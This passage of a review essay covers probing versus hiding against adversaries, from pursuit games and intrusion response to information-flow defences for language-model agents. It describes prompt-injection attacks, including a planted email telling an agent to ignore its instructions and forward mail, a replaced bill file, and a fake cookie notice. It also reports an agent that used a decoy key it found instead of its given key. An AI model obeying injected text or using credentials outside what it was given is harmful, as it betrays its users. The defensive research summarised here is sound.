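| Every 20 steps | 48.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Every 40 steps | 57.6% | 41.6% | 1.0% |
| Every 50 steps | 27.6% | 27.4% | 45.0% |
| P-DQN (learned) | 39.6% | 4.2% | 56.4% |
| LIAM (learned, predicts the opponent) | 57.0% | 42.8% | 0.2% |
| SHADOW | 62.0% | 35.0% | 3.0% |

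A pursuer that never asks and one that asks every 5 steps catch the evader almost equally often. The first usually fails because it can't find the evader, and the second usually fails because the evader shoots it. P-DQN, which learns steering and asking together, rarely gets shot but runs out of time in more than half of its games. Two other learned methods are similarly cautious and catch the evader in only about a quarter of their games.

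SHADOW beats the best fixed schedule by only 4.4 percentage points, so most of the benefit seems to come from asking at roughly the right rate. But that rate is easy to miss, since waiting 50 steps instead of 40 cuts the success rate by more than half. An agent that doesn't know the best interval in advance therefore has more to gain from a method that adapts. In the last phase of training, SHADOW improved without asking more often. It spaced its queries better, about 30 steps apart on average, and tended to ask when its predictions had become uncertain.

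The advantage also depends on the opponent. SHADOW caught 60% of the evaders trained with one of the other methods but only 37% of those trained with P-DQN. It caught 29% of LIAM's evaders, slightly less than the 32% caught with a fixed schedule.

La Gatta and colleagues also calculate the pursuer's break-even fee per query by dividing its average payoff when queries are free by the average number of queries. The fee is 31.5 if neither player has a component for predicting the other, 52.1 if only the pursuer has one, and 13.1 if only the evader does. A query is therefore worth much less when the opponent can make good use of what it reveals. To judge whether a probe is worthwhile, an agent has to estimate both what it will learn and what the opponent will learn.

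### Using a secret without revealing it

An agent can learn something secretly and still give itself away by acting on it. During the Second World War, the Allies could read German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine. If they had avoided every attack they read about, the Germans would have realised that the Allies could read their messages and changed the cipher.

*Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) models this as a repeated guessing game. In each round, an informed player knows what the opponent will do and can either guess correctly, for a payoff of 1, or miss on purpose, for a payoff of 0. The opponent thinks the player is guessing with some unknown chance of success and updates its estimate of that chance after every round. Once the estimate exceeds a threshold c, the opponent leaves for good.

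Suppose the estimate starts at 1/8 and becomes (1 + s)/(8 + n) after s correct guesses in n rounds, and the opponent leaves if it exceeds 1/4. One correct guess in the first round raises the estimate to 2/9, so the opponent stays. A second correct guess in the next round raises it to 3/10, and the opponent leaves. If the player misses twice between the two correct guesses, the second one brings the estimate to exactly 1/4 and the game continues.

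The best sequence depends on the player's discount factor:

| Discount factor | Best sequence |
|---|---|
| Below 0.755 | Correct, correct; the opponent leaves |
| 0.755 to 0.819 | Correct, miss, miss, correct, correct; the opponent leaves |
| Above 0.819 | Correct, miss, miss, correct, then three misses before every further correct guess |

The upper limit comes from comparing the player's two options once the estimate has reached 1/4. The player can guess correctly one last time for a payoff of 1, or miss three times and then guess correctly twice, which is worth δ³ + δ⁴ and also ends the game. Waiting is better if δ is above 0.819. The player then faces the same choice again before the second correct guess, and so keeps the opponent in the game forever. The lower limit comes from δ² + δ³ = 1, because the first delay takes only two misses.

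A patient player uses the secret in only a quarter of the rounds, which matches the opponent's threshold. With a more suspicious opponent, pretending not to know is less attractive because each correct guess requires more misses. If the threshold were 5%, the player would have to miss 19 times between correct guesses, which would be worthwhile only if the discount factor were above about 0.965.

Wang acknowledges that the opponent in the model is mechanical. A real opponent would probably notice if somebody always missed three times and then succeeded, because that doesn't look like guessing. The model also gives every round the same stakes, but in practice an agent with a secret would often do better to save it for the rounds that matter most, even if the opponent isn't yet suspicious. Wang describes an experimental paper by Lee (2023) that fits this idea. In its two-stage game, an informed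 player uses the information immediately if the first stage is valuable, but otherwise pretends to be uninformed until the second.

Opponents can benefit from being spied on if they know about it. Wang reports that Solan and Yariv showed in 2004 that such players can use the spying to commit themselves, because the spy will see their choice and respond to it. Similarly, Barrachina and colleagues found that a monopolist benefits when a potential competitor spies on its expansion plans, provided both firms know how accurate the spying is, and that the benefit grows with the accuracy. In Howard's bidding example, the information could even have negative value for the spy if the rival knew about the espionage.

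### When both sides are hiding something

*Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026) describes a game in which Blue travels through a road network to one of two goals, and Red attacks roads to make them harder to use. Red doesn't know which goal Blue is heading for, and Blue doesn't know which roads Red can attack. Every move can reveal something about the player who makes it, and neither player has a separate probe.

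In one example, only Red has a secret. Blue knows that Red is 80% likely to be type 1 and 20% likely to be type 2. The two types can attack different roads. If Blue knew that it faced type 2, Red's best first move would be a more damaging attack that only type 2 can make. When the type is secret, both types start with the same milder attack. Red gives up some immediate damage, but Blue still doesn't know which type it faces and has to choose a compromise route. Blue's loss on that route is 14 against type 1 and 29 against type 2, or 17 on average. A different route would reduce the loss against type 2 but raise it to 53 against type 1.

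Blue's belief stays at 80% and 20% throughout this deception. Rostobaya and colleagues point out that maximizing Blue's uncertainty, by moving the belief to 50% each, isn't optimal here because Red conceals its type only to make Blue's journey more expensive.

When only Blue has a secret, it sometimes sets out along the route that would suit the other goal. It does this 11% of the time when heading for the first goal, which has a prior probability of 60%, and 81% of the time when heading for the second. Seeing Blue take the usual route to the first goal therefore raises Red's belief in that goal only from 60% to about 62%. Red has to choose which roads to attack before it knows Blue's goal, and Blue's average cost falls from 19.6 to 14.5.

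The next table shows Blue's average cost when Red's type is also uncertain.

| Who has a secret | Blue's average cost |
|---|---|
| Neither player | 18.76 |
| Only Red | 20.3 |
| Only Blue | 14.7 |
| Both players | 18.41 |

Each secret helps the player who has it, but when both have one, the effects almost cancel out. Red's secret raises Blue's cost by about 8% if Blue's goal is known and by 25% if it isn't. Blue's secret lowers the cost by about 22% if Red's type is known but by only 9% if it isn't. Rostobaya and colleagues prove that in their game, whenever both players having secrets increases the relative effect of one secret, it reduces the relative effect of the other. The percentages come from a single small network, so they are weak evidence of how much deception helps elsewhere.

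### Tipping off an intruder

Security teams face the same problem when they suspect somebody has broken into their network. Van Dijk and colleagues note that defenders try to hide that they have detected an intruder, because an intruder who finds out can change methods and become hard to detect again.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, lists probing the intruder's infrastructure as a common mistake. Examples include pinging a server that the malware contacts, looking up its address, or opening it in a browser. These probes only gather information, but the intruder may be watching the server and can notice that someone is interested in it.

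Acting too early can have the same effect. A team that starts cleaning machines before saving their memory may destroy evidence and alert the intruder. If it blocks the servers the intruder is using, the intruder can easily switch to others, and the team can no longer see what the intruder is doing. Resetting a few passwords often fails because the intruder probably has more. An intruder who realises the team has found them may hide or do more damage, such as setting off ransomware.

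The advisory recommends first collecting logs and other evidence, then taking steps that don't reveal the discovery. Reading logs the network already records is much closer to the harmless probe in version 1 of the doors, and so is using decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. The team should also discuss the incident over a separate channel, in case the intruder is reading its email. To limit the damage without alerting the intruder, the team can reduce the privileges of the affected accounts instead of closing them.

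Waiting is also risky, because the intruder is still inside. In the SolarWinds attack, victims installed a software update that contained malicious code. CyOTE (2025), a programme that studies how to detect attacks on industrial systems, reports that the compromise lasted nine months and that the attackers probably added other ways back into many of the victims' networks. But few victims saw any more activity after the initial infection. The case shows what intruders can do with extra time, but not what happens when a team knows about them and deliberately waits.

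A made-up example shows how to weigh the risk of acting too early against the damage done by waiting. Suppose that a team acting today has a 60% chance of missing something, in which case the intruder survives and the team loses 100. Each day of quiet investigation removes a quarter of the remaining chance but lets the intruder do damage worth 5. The first day of waiting reduces the expected loss from the intruder surviving by 15, the second by about 11, the third by about 8 and the fourth by about 6. The fifth would reduce it by less than 5, so the team should act after four days. If the intruder did damage worth 20 a day, the team should act immediately. It should also act immediately if the intruder was adding new ways back in as fast as the team was finding the old ones, because waiting would not make success more likely.

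The advisory doesn't always recommend secrecy. It says that organisations should immediately patch known vulnerabilities in internet-facing devices, starting with the one the intruder used if they know which it was. This makes sense if leaving them open would let in more attackers, but the intruder might well notice the patching, so it conflicts with the advice not to reveal the discovery. The team has to decide whether letting in more attackers or alerting this one is the greater risk.

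This advice is also getting old. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has archived its press release about the advisory and warns that archived material may not reflect current policy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020) lists its last update as 2 September 2020. The reasons for not alerting an intruder don't depend on the date, but the specific steps may be outdated, so a team dealing with an intrusion now would need to check them against newer official instructions.

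## Plans that work whether or not the adversary is there

A team that suspects an intrusion can lose by either probing or waiting. It may do better with defences that don't depend on knowing whether an adversary is there. One is a plan that gives the same result either way. Another is an alarm, separate from the plan, that goes off only when an intruder touches it.

### The worst-case plan

The cautious plan from the earlier payoff example is worth 2 whether or not an adversary is active, while the bold plan is worth 10 or −20. This makes the cautious plan the worst-case (maximin) plan, the one with the highest minimum payoff. In symbols, Low chooses the action a that achieves

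maxₐ minₛ U(a, s).

The formula contains no probabilities, so Low can use it without any idea how common adversaries are. Whether the cautious plan is also best on average depends on p, the chance that an adversary is active. It beats the bold plan if p is above the 4/15 found earlier. To beat the damaging probe, which cuts the bold plan's success payoff to 4, it needs

2 > 4(1 − p) + 2p − c, or equivalently c > 2(1 − p),

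where c is the fee for probing. With a fee of 1, Low should use the bold plan if p is below 25%, probe if p is between 25% and 50%, and use the cautious plan above that. With a fee of more than about 1.47, probing is never best. If the probe is free, the cautious plan never beats it, because Low can still fall back on the cautious plan afterwards.

The worst-case rule is much more conservative than this. Any fee c lowers the minimum payoff from 2 to 2 − c, so the rule excludes every probe with a fee. At p = 0.2, it excludes a harmless probe with a fee of 0.01, even though that probe would raise the average payoff from 2 to 8.39. If only one agent in a hundred faces an adversary, the rule still selects the cautious plan, whose payoff of 2 is 7.7 below the bold plan's average of 9.7.

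Sometimes no single action guarantees any chance of success, but a random choice does. In version 2 of the doors, tossing a coin to choose between A and B succeeds half the time, whatever High did. At p = 0.2, this is worse than the 80% chance from opening A, but it doesn't require an estimate of p.

Low can also try to improve the cautious plan. The better that plan is, the less Low needs to know about whether an adversary is active. If the cautious plan were worth 6 instead of 2, the bold plan would be better only for p below about 13%. The damaging probe would be useless, because the bold plan, once weakened, would be worth less than the cautious one even with no active adversary.

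### Noninterference for integrity

Noninterference can protect actions from untrusted input as well as secrets from observers. In this integrity version, the purge deletes the attacker's inputs from a sequence w, and act(w) stands for the protected actions that the agent takes. The agent satisfies the property if

act(w) = act(purge(w)) for every sequence w.

Such an agent takes the same protected actions with or without an attacker, so it doesn't need to detect one. Its owner wants the attacker's inputs to have no effect on the agent's actions, and can reasonably also want those inputs to show up in the sensor readings, as the plant operator with a watermark did.

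*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) relates current designs to Biba's integrity model, which has two rules. A program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's trust level, and no program may write to anything above its own level. So a program that has read a stranger's web page can't then make a payment.

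### Agents that read hostile text

Software agents built on language models need this kind of protection. The model carries out requests by calling tools, which are programs that read email, search the web or transfer money. The results come back as text in the same stream as the user's instructions, so the model may obey commands planted in them, an attack called prompt injection. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent emails, one of which tells the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker.

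An agent that tries to recognise hostile text has to judge again with every message whether an adversary is there. Narisetty and colleagues report that attacks designed against twelve published defences, most based on training or detection, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. In another test they cite, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred.

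CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does not need to recognise attacks. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that says which tools to call and in what order. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address, but has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

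The labels are necessary because separating the two models protects only the choice of tools. A hostile email can't add a payment to the program, but it could supply a false account number for a payment already in the program. The policy can block that payment because the number came from an untrusted source.

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, plans one step at a time. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the text.

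The model can also open the variable, but this makes its whole context untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential actions such as payments. This is much like the probe in version 2 of the doors, because the agent learns what the text says but can no longer take the actions it needed the information for. FIDES offers a less damaging probe, in which a quarantined model answers a yes-or-no question about the text. An attacker can then influence only one bit of the planner's input, and the owner may decide that this is safe enough to leave the agent free to act.

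Neither system fully satisfies noninterference. Costa and colleagues considered the confidentiality version too restrictive, because once an agent had used a tool to read secrets, it would essentially be forbidden from using any tool that writes public data. FIDES instead stops secrets from being copied into public places, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. Both systems also let hostile text affect unprotected results. For instance, an email can still cause the quarantined model to produce an empty summary.

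### The cost in completed tasks

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, and attacks on them. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with the checks on. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

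| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Share of tasks that are data-dependent | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

A task is data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data contain, such as forwarding the last three emails. The agent can plan such a task without ever needing the hidden answer. In a data-dependent task, such as doing whatever a to-do list says, the right action depends on text that the agent can't safely read. Many of the banking failures come from data-dependent tasks where the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions. Other failures are the model's mistakes in handling variables, which a better model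 can avoid. Replacing GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model, raised FIDES from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks.

Narisetty and colleagues cite the original result for CaMeL, which completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens (units of text that the models process). Later reruns found a much larger loss. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policy checks, and also cited results for TypeGuard, which enforces similar policies. *SPA* (2026) tests flow checks in an agent that writes its plan before reading any untrusted text.

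| System and tasks | Completed without flow checks | Completed with flow checks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2, banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5, banking | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| TypeGuard, Slack | 71.4% | 38.1% |
| SPA, average of all four environments | 53.0% | 29.0% |

The checks remove nearly half of the completed tasks in every row. They may add little security, because fixing the plan in advance already defeats most attacks. In SPA, only four attacks in 949 runs succeeded without the checks, and none succeeded with them. If every run faced an attack, and the checks caused as many tasks to fail in those runs as in normal ones, they would be worthwhile on average only if one successful attack did more harm than about 57 failed tasks, as a fraudulent bank transfer might. But these attacks come from a fixed set, and an attacker who studied the system might succeed more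 often, so the four successes may understate the value of the checks.

Narisetty and colleagues stress that nearly all such results come from fixed attacks. They tried one adaptive attack on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. Progent had reduced the success rate of ordinary injections from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is mildly encouraging, but they used a small model and a single hand-written attack.

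### Recovering the lost tasks

Much of the work in 2026 tries to make the robust plan more productive. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES with a planner called Prudentia, which tells the model what the policies are and what it will lose by opening a variable, and requires it to justify opening one first. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of the AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action.

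Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which means declaring it trusted. If an email contains ten things to do, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals and endorsements as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over all completed tasks), although it completed slightly fewer tasks. No attacks succeeded, but this partly reflects an assumption that the user would notice and refuse any hostile action.

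Asking a person is also a probe, and it uses up their attention. People who get too many requests stop reading them. *Trident* (2026) measures what happens if the user approves everything. The success rate of attacks on FIDES rises from almost zero to about 6%, while attacks on Trident, a design with three models, succeed about 4% of the time. Trident completes 53% to 64% of attacked runs on AgentDojo's data-dependent tasks, compared with 14% to 22% for CaMeL and for FIDES without approvals. So some of the lost tasks are recoverable, but security then depends on how carefully someone reads the requests.

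Garby and colleagues aim for a stronger guarantee. They found that CaMeL's labels can miss a leak when the program skips a step. Suppose a flag starts as true, and the program clears it only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the clearing step never runs, so the flag keeps its public label even though its value reveals that the balance is high. They also found that inserting untrusted text into a longer string made it trusted, which is a failure of integrity.

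LLMbda, their language for writing agents, has a computer-checked proof of probabilistic noninterference. Changing the untrusted inputs can affect the probabilities of a program's trusted results only by changing how likely the program is to finish. If the program fails to finish 2% of the time with one set of untrusted inputs and 4% with another, the two distributions of trusted results differ by at most the average, 3 percentage points.

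Randori, an agent written in this language, practises its plan in a simulated environment before touching real data. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. The false bill got through because Randori's plans may endorse data in advance. Without endorsement, Randori blocks this attack but completes fewer tasks, 62.5% instead of 75% with Qwen3.7-plus. No labelling scheme can avoid this trade-off when the user asks the agent to obey an untrusted document.

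Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planner write a complete program before the agent looks at the screen, with branches for what it might show. These plans average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without this restriction, the restricted version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

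The attacker can't add actions to such a program but can influence which branch it takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it because its plan included dismissing cookie notices. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm, but attacks got past both defences. Fixing the plan in advance is therefore weaker than integrity noninterference, which would also prevent hostile input from affecting which branch the program takes.

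All these systems also depend on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues point out that if a user pastes hostile text into a request, the system treats it as trusted, and in FIDES a missing label counts as trusted too.

### Decoys as passive alarms

An agent with a robust plan may never learn that someone attacked it. In that case it can't report the attacker, remove them or prepare for an attack by another route. A decoy, which is a file, account or password with no legitimate use, can provide some information about an attack without interrupting the main task. Anyone who touches the decoy is probably an intruder, so the intruder in effect performs the test that the agent would otherwise have to run. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists several kinds of decoy, including fake database records and honeywords, which are false passwords stored among real ones. If someone steals the password file and logs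 in with a honeyword, the server raises an alarm.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of catching an intruder who picks one password or key at random. With m real credentials, k decoys and a probability β that the detector misses a stolen decoy, the chance is

k/(m + k) × (1 − β).

With four real credentials, six decoys and a 5% miss rate, this is 57%. Adding decoys helps only if the intruder can't tell them from the real ones. Automatically generated decoys may have a telltale length or prefix. *SoK* (2025), a review of decoy systems, describes a language-model tool that finds their weaknesses automatically, and an intruder could do the same.

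In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys against language-model agents acting as attackers. The target was a simulated server with a page that leaked a real access key. In an initial trial with decoys elsewhere on the server, the agent ignored them all, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the server, with 20 sessions for each.

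| Server | Attacker exported the records | Server identified and blocked the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced by a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak is a robust plan. It protected the records in every session, but it did not reveal who had attacked the server. Adding a decoy provided that information for all but one attacker, which read the decoy key but then tried a different, invalid one. The decoy gave no measurable extra protection. The attacking models were small, and with only 20 sessions, the true rate of successful exports from either protected server could be as high as 16%.

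Legitimate users are supposed to leave decoys alone, but a legitimate AI agent may use one. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent that had the correct key in its instructions found the decoy key, used it instead and lost its access. A different legitimate agent saw the decoy and ignored it. These are single cases, so they don't give a false-alarm rate, but even a low rate matters when intruders are rare. Suppose one session in a thousand is an intrusion and the decoy catches 95% of intruders. If 0.1% of legitimate sessions also touch the decoy, about half of all alarms are false, and if 1% do, the share rises to 91%. Ghifiardi recommends narrow, reversible responses, such as blocking one client for 15 minutes.

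Silence is weaker evidence than an alarm. Suppose an intruder is 50% likely and the decoys catch 57% of intruders. If no alarm sounds, the chance of an intruder falls only to 30%, which is still too high for the bold plan. Low could switch to that plan only if the decoys caught more than about 64% of intruders. Decoys also miss anyone who already has a working password or who attacks through a route without decoys. Silence in the first hour means little if intruders usually wait for days.

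### When the observations look normal

If an attacker controls what an agent sees, the absence of any sign of attack may not be evidence that the agent is safe. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards how to act on their observations. The attacker alters the observations so that the agent chooses badly. In an illusory attack, the KL divergence between the normal and altered observations, taken over whole runs, cannot exceed a limit ε. If ε is zero, no test of the observations can detect the attack better than guessing, as with the attacks on control systems that no input can reveal.

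In the paper's simplest example, the world is in state 1 with probability 1/3 and state 2 with probability 2/3, and the agent must choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always shows the wrong state makes every choice wrong, but the agent then sees state 1 twice as often as it should, which makes the attack detectable. A perfect illusory attack always shows state 2 when the truth is state 1, and shows state 1 half the time when the truth is state 2. The agent sees state 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as it would without an attack, but what it sees is true only a third of the time. Its average reward falls from 1 to 1/6, compared with 0 under the detectable attack, so the attacker does less damage by staying hidden.

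Franzmeyer and colleagues tested several defences in four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Two of the defences were meant to make the agent robust. Randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the observations so that small alterations matter less, improved performance under attack by 61% when the attacker could make only small changes, but by only 15% when it could make large ones. Training the agent against an attacker in advance improved performance by 10% for small changes and 8% for large ones.

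An anomaly detector with a 3% false-alarm rate caught almost all ordinary attacks but very few illusory ones. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also spotted the ordinary attacks, but there was no significant difference between how often they judged illusory attacks and normal runs suspicious. The group was small, the videos were short, and the attacker knew how the simulated world behaved, which a real attacker might not.

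A robust plan can still help when detection fails. In the two-state example, the agent could ignore its observations and always choose the action for state 2. It would then be right two thirds of the time, whatever false observations it received. An agent that trusts its observations is always right without an attack and right a third of the time under the perfect illusory attack. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, ignoring the observations is better when the chance of an attack is above one half. Below that, the agent should trust its observations, even though it can't check them. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend protecting the observation channels, which would lower the chance of an attack and let the agent keep using its observations.
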